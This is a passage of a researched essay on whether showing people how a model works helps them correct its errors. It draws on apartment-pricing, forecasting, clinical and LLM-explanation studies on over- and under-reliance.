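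These rejections may have an explanation other than overconfidence. A participant who had learned the algorithm's steps could have used them to choose a first order close to the algorithm's. Keeping that order counted as rejecting the recommendation, even though the participant had followed the algorithm's method. Something similar seems to have happened in the pilot for Experiment 3 of the apartment study, where people's first prices already reflected the visible formula. Measuring how far each final order was from the algorithm's would help show whether it happened here too.

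How much people say they trust an algorithm can also differ from how much they follow it. At the end of the bread experiment, people who had seen both the reasoning and the steps gave the algorithm an average trust rating of 4.33 out of 7, slightly above the black-box group's 4.09, even though they had followed it less.

### When a model looks too simple

People may also overrule a visible model because they think it is too simple. Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (*Production and Operations Management*). Participants in their laboratory experiments received identical advice from algorithms that differed in complexity and in how much the researchers revealed about them. Participants who thought a revealed algorithm was too simple used its advice much less, but thinking it was too complex had no significant effect.

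People judged the algorithm by comparing its complexity with what they thought the task needed. A three-week average might seem adequate for ordering bread but far too simple for predicting fashion. Another possible explanation of the Tapestry result, then, is that allocators overruled the simple algorithm because they had a low opinion of it, and they may not have overestimated how well they understood it.

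But people can also rely on a model more because it looks simple. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a score, which adds up points, or as a set of logical rules that always gives the same result. For example, a score might give one point for each of three warning signs, A, B and C, and raise an alarm at two points. The equivalent rules would raise an alarm for A and B, A and C, or B and C.

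People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole numbers with decimals, people treated it much as they treated the rules. In the example, each sign might be worth 1.37 points, with an alarm at 2.5, and the decisions would stay the same. Decimals make the sum more tedious and the model look more complicated, and either could have made people less willing to rely on it.

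These results are compatible if people distinguish a model that is easy to read from one that is too simple for its task. People may rely too much on an easy-to-read model that seems adequate, but overrule one that seems inadequate. This is a conjecture, since neither experiment varied both readability and apparent adequacy. The two-feature apartment model could provoke either reaction, because some people may like its clarity and others may distrust a price based on bathrooms and floor space. If the two reactions roughly cancelled out, the average person would follow the model about as closely as a black box, which is what happened on ordinary apartments.

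### What decides which error people make

Expertise probably matters, because a person needs some knowledge of the subject to challenge an explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which laypeople and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also read a language model's explanation. The explanations also often made them more confident in the wrong answer.

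The doctors resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. The written explanations didn't make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone, but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. These explanations gave reasons for a diagnosis without showing how the AI worked, so people may react differently to seeing a model's weights.

Training does not always prevent overreliance. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an AI's help, and explanations in words led them to rely on it too much. Professionals can also rely on a model too little, as the allocators at Tapestry did. People who know more about a subject have better grounds for objecting to a model, but they can also more easily construct a convincing story about why it must be wrong.

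The difficulty of the decision may matter for a similar reason. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The three-bathroom apartment doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because people need no special knowledge to see that the price is too high, yet seeing the weights made them correct it less.

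The evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty changes how people respond to transparent models. DeStefano and colleagues found that allocators preferred the uninterpretable model when they perceived high uncertainty. In the bread experiment, people followed the algorithm more often overall when demand was variable (48.3% of rounds) than when it was steady (37.5%), though they trusted it less. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people doubted their own judgement even more than they doubted the algorithm. Showing the algorithm's steps reduced adoption by about nine percentage points whether demand was steady or variable, so uncertainty doesn't seem to have changed the effect of transparency there.

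None of these studies varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same. Participants in the apartment experiments earned a fixed fee and corrected the model too little. The bread shop managers played for a bonus and the allocators were doing their jobs, and both groups overruled their algorithms too often. People with something to gain may look harder for mistakes, and so see some that aren't there. But the studies also differed in tasks, models and the number of atypical cases, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

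Whether people form their own opinion first may also matter. The bread shop managers had already chosen an order, and the algorithms' recommendations at Tapestry conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements. People in the first two apartment experiments hadn't estimated a price themselves before seeing the model's prediction. But people in Experiment 3 had, and those who saw the model's weights moved towards its predictions at least as far as those who didn't.

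Unlike the bread shop managers, people in Experiment 3 never learned how far off the model's prices were. When demand varies, even a perfect order is usually too high or too low for the day, and a manager may take that for a flaw in the algorithm. People with variable demand at first followed the algorithm far more often than those with steady demand, but their use of it then fell by about one percentage point per round. Altintas and colleagues suspect that they judged it by how closely it matched the next day's sales, although it was designed to maximise profit over many days. People who can see the algorithm's steps have an obvious place to look for the supposed flaw, but whether this makes them quicker to overrule it is untested.

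## How far should people depart from the model, and how far do they?

The fourth premise of the argument for transparency is that people who notice a problem correct the model by about the right amount. The larger the model's error, the less precise their correction needs to be to improve on it. If a case needs a correction of c = a − m and the person corrects by k = u_a − m, their prediction error is |c − k|, while someone who copies the model has an error of |c|. The person therefore improves on the model whenever they move in the right direction by less than twice the correction needed.

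The two-feature model overpriced the real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms by $541,000, so any cut of less than $1,082,000 would have reduced the error. It underpriced an ordinary two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment by $20,000, so only an increase of less than $40,000 would have helped. A person who knows the direction of a large error can improve the prediction even with a quite imprecise correction, but almost any noticeable change to a good prediction makes it worse.

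### What two extra bathrooms are worth

The two-feature formula's price for the invented three-bathroom apartment consists of $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and $816,000 for everything else. The right correction is a cut of $700,000 if buyers would pay nothing for those two bathrooms, or $350,000 if they would pay half the formula's rate.

The prices people gave imply a value for those bathrooms, assuming that $816,000 is about right for the rest of the apartment.

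| Group | Average price | Implied value of two extra bathrooms | Value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, visible weights | $1.43 million | $614,000 | $307,000 |
| Experiment 1, black box | $1.30 million | $484,000 | $242,000 |
| Experiment 4, either display with the alert | $1.27 million | $454,000 | $227,000 |

Even people who had just read that the layout was unusual in effect valued each extra bathroom at about two-thirds of the formula's rate. That seems far too much for a home with one bedroom, but we can't work out the right figure from the sales that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list. Two of their one-bedroom apartments have 750 square feet. The one with a single bathroom sold for $849,000 and the one with two sold for $649,000, which, taken literally, would mean that the second bathroom lowered the price by $200,000.

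More likely, the apartments differed in other ways. The cheaper one spent 225 days on the market, compared with 51 for the other, so buyers may have disliked something that the data don't record. Prices also vary a lot among ordinary apartments. Another one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment, only 38 square feet larger, sold for $1,170,000. One or two odd sales therefore aren't enough to estimate the value of a bathroom.

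A person can use knowledge that isn't in the data. Someone who wants a second bathroom could buy a one-bathroom apartment and pay a builder to add one, if the building allows it. The cost and trouble of doing so put a rough ceiling on what an extra bathroom is worth. A builder could estimate this ceiling fairly well, while someone who has never renovated a home might know only that $350,000 sounds high. Although both see the same screen, the builder can justify a larger and more exact correction.

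### Combining two uncertain estimates

Statistics offers a simple rule for combining the model's prediction with a person's own estimate. If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the person's estimate is

w = s_m² / (s_m² + s_p²)

where s_m is the typical size of the model's error and s_p is the typical size of the person's. The justified correction is w times the gap between the two estimates.

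Suppose a person thinks an apartment is worth $900,000, and the model predicts $1,500,000. If the person's estimates are typically off by $300,000 and the model's by $200,000, w is about 0.31, and they should cut the model's price by about $185,000. If, without changing their own estimate, they realise that the model is typically off by $600,000 for this kind of layout, w rises to 0.8 and they should cut the model's price by $480,000.

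People's estimates are rarely independent of the model's, because people anchor on the model's price and can adopt its formula when they can see it. Averaging the two estimates then counts the model's error twice.

### The dispute over exceptions

Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued about when to overrule a formula. Meehl's broken-leg example shows that a person may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The dispute is about how often people who overrule a formula really have such a fact.

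In a later chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) review the evidence. They call a prediction "clinical" when a person combines the information in their head, and "statistical" when a formula combines it. They report that close to 140 studies have compared the two, and that very few favoured the clinician. For example, loan officers who had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt were 74% accurate, compared with 82% for a formula.

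Extra information did not always help people beat the formula. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers met the prisoners and had their records, but their ratings barely correlated with what happened in the year after release (0.06 at most). A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is still weak.

Most of these studies compared a person with a formula. Dawes and colleagues knew of only a few tests in which people saw the formula's answer and could change it, as with a decision aid. In those tests, people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which baseball players had won an award, and told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball may have been more likely to remember the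 winner, but they did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following the rule.

If the rule was 70% accurate and got 14 answers right, there were 20 questions. Someone who overruled it on five of them at random would lose about 3.5 correct answers and gain at most 1.5. To beat the rule, they would have to find questions on which it was more likely to be wrong than right, although it was wrong on only 30% of questions overall. A vague feeling that a case is different usually won't identify those questions.

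Dawes had also tested apparent exceptions at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department planned to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screening, but secretly included some below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant with a comparable strength had passed the screening. The test shows why a striking fact about one case may be a poor reason to overrule a formula, since the same fact may be true of many cases that the formula already handles well. It doesn't show whether the applicants below the cut-off would have done well if admitted.

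Dawes and colleagues also describe research that splits people's judgements into random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, and a consistent remainder. Any skill at reading unusual combinations should appear in the remainder, but the remainder was unrelated to accuracy. This is evidence against trusting intuition about combinations in general. Intuition could still help with obvious exceptions, such as three bathrooms for one bedroom, which may be too rare to affect a correlation across many ordinary cases.

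The best evidence that people can predict better than a model comes from medicine. In one study, a critical care doctor made better predictions than APACHE-II, a system that scores patients' acute condition and chronic health. In another, doctors made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. In both, the doctors had seen the patients and may have noticed things that the formula didn't include. Dawes and colleagues reply that researchers could add those observations to the formula, and note that a newer version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did. Adding observations works for signs that doctors see often enough to record. It is much less useful in "broken-leg" cases, where a rare fact changes the prediction, because nobody can list every such fact in advance.

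Blattberg and Hoch recommended a compromise of "50% model and 50% manager" for business forecasting, where managers had information that the models lacked. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the person adds. Overruling a formula is easier to justify with a fact it omits than with a different opinion about facts it already uses. For example, the two-feature apartment model omits the number of bedrooms, but the eight-feature one includes it.

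### Forecasts and special events

Sales forecasting has produced much more evidence on the size of people's corrections. Many companies use software to forecast sales from past sales, and employees then adjust the forecasts. An upcoming promotion is a good reason to adjust one, because the software may have no data on it.

*Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (Goodwin and Fildes, 1999) examined whether a statistical forecast helps people predict sales when such events disturb the usual pattern. In this laboratory study, people ignored the statistical forecast when allowing for the effect of a promotion. Goodwin (2000) describes earlier research in which people made unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts and ignored forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

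Suppose the software forecasts sales of 200 boxes in a normal week, and promotions usually add 80. The forecast for a promotion week should then be 280. Someone who ignores the software and relies on memory of the last promotion, when 240 boxes were sold, will miss any growth in ordinary sales since then. In a week without a promotion, forecasters should usually leave the software's forecast unchanged.

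Events also differ in how much people can learn from the past. De Baets and Harvey, in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, classify events by their properties and the characteristics of their impact. A shop that has run ten similar promotions can estimate the right correction for the next one, but it has little evidence to use the first time its workers strike.

#### Adjustments at four companies

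*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) compared 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products with actual sales at three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers, which made pharmaceuticals, food and household goods, adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer adjusted 8% of its weekly forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another.

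The table shows how often each kind of adjustment went the wrong way, fell short or went too far. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Number | Wrong direction | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 34.4% | 33.6% | 32.0% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 28.3% | 46.5% | 25.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
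| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 50.6% | 17.0% | 32.4% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 20.5% | 46.3% | 33.2% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments helped at both kinds of company. The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the median error, and about half of them went the wrong way. The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean from 29.1% to 39.6%, so a minority of very bad adjustments must have outweighed many modest improvements. The later *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) again found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and suggested a general bias towards optimism.

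Percentage errors somewhat exaggerate the contrast between upward and downward adjustments. A forecast of 300 when sales are 100 is 200% too high, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low, so excessive increases can produce larger percentage errors than excessive cuts. This can't explain why upward adjustments went in the wrong direction more often. Some of them may not have been mistakes about demand, because the retailer's staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, and one manufacturer preferred to forecast too high.

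The downward adjustments resemble the apartment results in that the statistical prediction was usually too high and people tended to lower it by too little. People may have anchored on the prediction in both settings, but optimism about sales could also explain the companies' results.

#### Large and small changes

Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the forecaster's information was, since people with weak information may hedge by making a small change. They didn't measure reliability directly.

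Banning small adjustments would not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin tell practitioners that companies adjust too often, and ask whether accuracy would suffer if they made half as many adjustments. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smaller half of the adjustments from held-out test data, the retailer's mean error barely changed for upward adjustments (from 47.7% to 47.3%) and rose for downward ones (from 23.6% to 27.0%). Removing small adjustments in the wrong direction gains little because they do little damage, and many of the small downward adjustments had been useful.

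Halving every adjustment lowered the retailer's mean error for upward adjustments from 47.7% to 38.5%, but raised it for downward ones from 23.6% to 27.8%, because staff had often cut forecasts by too little already. A statistical model that used past forecasts to estimate how much weight to give each kind of adjustment did better, with errors of 27.4% and 18.9%. The software's own forecasts had errors of 30.3% and 35.2%, so the staff evidently had useful information, even when they raised forecasts, but gave it the wrong weight.

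The manufacturers' results for halving are harder to trust. For downward adjustments, the working paper gives a mean error of 52.6% for the software's forecasts, 29.8% for the staff's and 49.3% for the halved adjustments. Halving puts the forecast midway between the software's and the staff's, so its mean error can't be higher than the average of their errors, 41.2%, unless the figures leave out different cases.

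People may not learn the right weight from experience alone. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people kept making unnecessary adjustments even though a display showed that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Staff at the companies had even less help, because their software could not reliably show whether past adjustments had improved the forecasts.

The companies' records are evidence about how well people overrule a model in general. They can't show whether visible weights would make the corrections better or worse, because none of the companies varied how much of the forecasting method employees could see.

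### When rare losses outweigh ordinary gains

A way of presenting a model may help on typical cases and do harm on atypical ones. Let g be the average reduction in error per typical case, l the average increase per atypical case, and p the share of cases that are atypical. The average benefit per case is

(1 − p)g − pl

This becomes negative, so the presentation does net harm, once p is greater than g/(g + l).

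In an invented example, showing people a model's weights brings their predictions $5,000 closer to the sale price on each typical apartment and takes them $95,000 further away on each atypical one. The effects cancel out when 5% of apartments are atypical (5,000/100,000), because in every 100 apartments, total error falls by $475,000 on the typical ones and rises by $475,000 on the atypical ones. If 10 in every 100 are atypical, total error falls by $450,000 on the typical apartments and rises by $950,000 on the others.

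In the apartment experiments, showing people the model's weights did not measurably improve their accuracy on typical apartments. In Experiment 1, people who saw the two-feature model's weights had an average error $1,000 larger than people who didn't, and for the eight-feature model the average error was $14,000 larger. If g is zero, the break-even share is also zero, and any loss on atypical cases makes showing the weights harmful overall.

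However, a small gain could have gone undetected. The published test statistics imply a margin of roughly $13,000 either way for the two-feature comparison, so the true g could be as high as $12,000. On the three-bathroom apartment, visible weights raised people's average price by about $130,000 in Experiment 1 and by about $110,000 in Experiment 4 when there was no alert. If nearly everyone's price was too high, those figures are also estimates of l. If l is $110,000 and one apartment in 100 is like this, a gain of about $1,100 on each of the other 99 would offset the loss, and the experiments were far too small to detect a gain of that size.

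The estimate of l also comes from an apartment that the researchers invented because the model would price it badly. The model may price other odd layouts well, so the average loss over all atypical cases could be much smaller than $110,000. Nobody has measured that average.

The calculation so far treats every dollar of error as equally harmful. A buyer may hardly notice overpaying by $5,000, while overpaying by $500,000 may leave them unable to sell the apartment for what they owe on it. To allow for this, g and l should measure the harm errors do instead of their size. If each dollar of error on an atypical apartment in the invented example did ten times as much harm as a dollar on a typical one, l would rise to the equivalent of $950,000, and the break-even share would fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

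## Results from other tasks, users and kinds of explanation

The apartment experiments tested laypeople with two linear formulas and one kind of mistake. Doctors might make better use of an explanation, and a written reason might work differently from a list of weights. To find out, researchers have to score people separately on cases where the aid is wrong, because an average over all cases can obscure how they did on those cases. They also have to give some people the same predictions without the explanation, to tell whether the explanation or the prediction changed people's answers. None of the studies below repeats the apartment task, and several lack one of these comparisons.

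### Defendants and biographies from outside the training data

Most experiments on decision aids split one data set at random, train the model on one part and test people on the other. Liu, Lai and Tan argue in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that this favours the model and leaves people little room to improve on its predictions, because the test cases resemble the training cases. They therefore made half of their test cases out-of-distribution.

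Each participant predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short online biography described. For the pretrial task, the researchers built the model from data on defendants aged 25 or over and also tested it on younger ones. For the reoffending task, the dividing age was 26. For the biographies, they built the model from texts of at least 281 characters and also tested it on shorter ones.

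The table shows how often people without any AI were right, and how often the model was right on the same cases.

| Task | People, cases like the training data | Model, cases like the training data | People, out-of-distribution | Model, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

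The researchers picked the dividing lines and samples that made the model's accuracy drop most, so these drops may not be typical. In the two defendant tasks, the model's accuracy on young defendants was only a little above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged ten cases of each kind. The researchers randomly assigned them to six groups. One group had no AI, and two saw the model's predictions and explanations only on practice cases. The other three also saw them on the test cases. The explanations coloured each feature, or the most important words in a biography, to show which way each one pushed the prediction.

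On cases like the training data, people did worse than the model in every group and task (p < 0.001). On out-of-distribution cases, they roughly matched it in the defendant tasks but never significantly beat it, and still did worse on the biographies. The gap narrowed for defendants mainly because the model got worse, though people also got worse, by about five percentage points.

#### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

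In the pretrial task, people in all six groups agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones (p < 0.001). In the reoffending task, this was true in three groups. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at spotting an AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

But half of the groups saw no predictions on the test cases, and one had never seen any. When people in those groups "agreed" with the model, they had given the same answer independently. The difference appeared among them too, and they couldn't have been noticing mistakes in predictions they didn't see, so at least part of it must come from people and the model judging young defendants differently.

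In the pretrial task, people who saw the model's predictions for young defendants agreed with the wrong ones significantly more often than people who had never had any AI. So seeing the predictions led people towards the model's mistakes even outside the training data, much as seeing the apartment model's price did.

The overall pattern of agreement reversed for the biographies, with people agreeing with the model slightly more on the short, out-of-distribution texts than on the long ones. The difference was under four percentage points and significant in only one group. The researchers suggest that a long biography makes people confident in their own answer, while a short one leaves them unsure and more willing to follow the AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who never saw the AI also matched its correct predictions more often on short biographies and were more accurate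 on them.

These cases are also harder to recognize as atypical than the three-bathroom apartment. A 22-year-old defendant looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know that the training data included nobody under 25, whereas the apartment's room counts look odd whatever data the model was trained on. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hidden changes in the population than about visible oddities.

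#### Explanations that people can play with

Some participants could use sliders to change a defendant's age or number of past arrests, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. This should help people find where a model goes wrong. A user of the apartment formula could remove two bathrooms and see the price fall by $700,000 while the home stayed the same size.

The interactive versions did not make people significantly more accurate than the static ones did, or significantly less likely to agree with wrong predictions. People in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the others. In both defendant tasks, they were still more likely to call the AI's live help useful, so asking users what they think of an explanation would have favoured the interactive versions.

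They also reported different influences on their predictions. In the pretrial task, they were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were a better guide to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they more often named race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that letting people explore a model may reinforce their biases, although race did have some predictive value in that data set.

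Before the main experiment, 15 people tried the aids while thinking aloud. They tended to reject a prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One thought a drug offence was too minor to make a violation more likely, and another couldn't see why a violent offence would make a violation less likely. The researchers suggest that people charged with serious crimes may behave more carefully because they have more to lose, but participants found this hard to work out on their own.

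The experiment can't show whether explanations themselves helped or harmed, because everyone who saw a prediction on the test cases also saw an explanation.

### Doctors and nurses with a misleading model

Clinicians should be better than laypeople at noticing when a model's answer has a poor basis. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They judged two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions.

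The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see those predictions with or without an explanation that highlighted the parts of a medical image the model had used. They also made some of the models systematically biased. A standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%, but a biased model lowered it.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that explanations did not help clinicians recover the accuracy they lost when using biased AI. The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which clinicians know does not cause pneumonia.

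A highlighted bone may be too vague a warning, because it shows which part of the image influenced the model but leaves the clinician to work out what the model detected there and why it mattered. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because this patient has thin bones" would be much harder to accept. Clinicians may also have paid little attention to the highlighting, like the intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study, who looked mostly at the recommendation. Jabbour calls for tools that explain the reasons for a model's output in a way clinicians can understand.

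The explanations shown to clinicians did not undo the harm from a biased prediction, but there is no sign that they added to it. For the three-bathroom apartment, by contrast, seeing the weights made people correct the model less.

#### Nurses and the red bar

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past intensive care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient, which ideally would be high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others.

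Every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked with four versions of it:

- the display alone;
- the display with a percentage that predicted how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- the display with annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- the display with both the prediction and the annotations.

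*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures how well people tell the two kinds of patient apart. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate emergency patients three points higher on average than patients in no danger. The score falls by 100% if that gap shrinks to zero, and by 120% if nurses rate emergency patients 0.6 points lower than the others. The researchers report that participants given misleading predictions did consistently mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

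These participants often had the knowledge they needed. They easily handled some cases on their own that were hard for the algorithm, but got those cases wrong once they saw its misleading prediction. The researchers conclude that the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, and that laziness or deliberate reliance on the AI doesn't explain the result.

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. This comparison is the closest to the apartment experiments because everyone had the same patient data and the same prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. People followed the prediction even when the annotations didn't support it. Annotations without the bar could also mislead people, though their effect was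 weaker.

With these gains and losses, the break-even formula from the previous section implies that the aid would do net harm once about 36% of predictions were bad. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that every prediction is either as good as the best ones or as bad as the worst, and most fall in between. Another limitation is that nearly all the participants were students, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience.

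#### What an average leaves out

Specialists don't seem to gain much from explanations on average either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that influenced its prediction. The improvement from adding the highlights was not statistically significant.

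The neurosurgeons worked through the three conditions in order, so some of the gain could come from practice. The average of 88.5% could also combine better performance on scans the AI misread with worse performance on the rest, or the opposite.

Many studies don't measure accuracy, even though people can understand and trust an explanation and still reach a wrong diagnosis by following it. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight compared three kinds of explanation by asking 118 people without medical expertise about their understanding, trust and satisfaction. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated an explanation method as highly understandable and trustworthy.

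### Written explanations

People shown weights or highlighted images have to work out the reason for a prediction themselves. A language model can write the reason out, which saves them effort but may also make a mistake more convincing.

The skin diagnosis study described earlier found evidence of this among laypeople, whose accuracy fell further when a written explanation accompanied a wrong answer. Digital Health Insights reports that when the AI was right, the same kind of explanation raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone or pictures of similar conditions did. So the written explanations made laypeople follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, without helping them tell which it was.

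Doctors' accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, counting cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that adding explanations made the AI less helpful. Doctors resisted explanations that clashed with their own judgement, but doctors who are less swayed by bad explanations may also be less swayed by good ones.

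#### The same information in words, bars and colours

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* compares different ways of presenting the same explanation. The analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They saw each student's grades, background and finances, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then predicted again. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

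Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to it, shown as coloured cells in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, which was only about as high as the AI's own accuracy.

The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with their first choice. It separates cases where the first choice was correct, so switching was a mistake, from cases where it was wrong and switching corrected it.

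| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

A useful explanation would widen the gap between how often people accept the AI's view when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. The text explanation nearly closed that gap for people without experience of AI, who accepted the AI's view about three times out of four in both cases. The bar chart had an even worse effect on experienced people, who switched to the AI's view more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

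These comparisons need caution because the researchers explored the data after their original plan had failed, and some of the groups in the table must be small. The study also had two rounds. The first tested coloured cells and a condition with no explanation, using AI suggestions that the researchers chose by hand. The second tested the text and the bar chart, using suggestions from a real model. Some of the persuasive power of the text and the bar chart may therefore come from the difference in suggestions.

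The statistical model gives similar results. For people without AI experience, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 21.7. For people with AI experience, the estimate is about 1.8 times.

Few participants can have read the text closely. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. Everyone's first choice in that case already matched the AI's suggestion, so they had little reason to read on. But if people also stop reading when the AI agrees with them in real work, they will skip the explanation whenever they and the AI make the same mistake.

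#### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. Developers usually train such models to give correct answers or to write text that people like. The study's task was to judge whether a short social media post came from a person or from an AI that had rewritten a summary of a person's post.

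Each explanation was a short list of things to look for, such as a type of phrase, with examples from the post but no verdict. The researchers hoped this would make people examine the text for themselves.

At first, volunteers could hardly tell human posts from AI posts when given explanations by leading language models. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time. They judged as human 61.2% of the human posts and 58.8% of the AI posts.

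One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. An AI-written post describes someone as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. An explanation could highlight the neatly balanced emotions, which suggest an AI, or informal words like "pumped" and "nervous", which suggest a person. A reader who checks the post will find both. The language models often pointed to signs of human writing, even in AI-written posts.

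The researchers then used the volunteers' decisions to build a simulator that predicts how likely people are to judge a post correctly after reading an explanation. They trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that score well on the simulator. The reward for each explanation was 1 + log q, with a minimum of −5, where q is the predicted chance of a correct decision. A predicted chance of 90% gave a reward of about 0.89, and a chance of 10% gave about −1.30. The researchers subtracted small penalties for length and for departing too far from the original model.

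In a randomized trial with 693 new participants, people who read these explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.4% to 66.8%). The best of three alternatives, which used the same method but learned from the decisions of a language model playing the part of a person, resulted in 55.1% accuracy. When the explanations came from training on an AI judge's preferences, people were right 51.0% of the time. That judge had usually preferred explanations suggesting a human author, even for AI posts.

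This is good evidence that explanations can improve decisions if developers train them for that purpose, but weaker evidence that they help people catch an AI's mistakes. Qwen may have identified who wrote each post and selected clues that pointed to that answer. A reader who follows those clues will do well when Qwen is right and badly when it isn't, as with an explicit recommendation. The main results combine both kinds of case. The trial also had no group without explanations, so we don't know how well people would have done by reading the posts alone.

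### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

An explanation is more likely to reduce overreliance when checking it also checks the answer. Suppose an aid reports that 8,633 is not prime. A person would have to try many divisions to confirm this, but if the aid adds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, one multiplication is enough. An aid that wrongly called a prime number composite could not give two factors that pass this test, so checking its explanation would reveal the mistake.

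With the apartment formula, by contrast, a user can confirm that every step of the sum for the three-bathroom apartment is correct without learning whether buyers would pay the predicted price.

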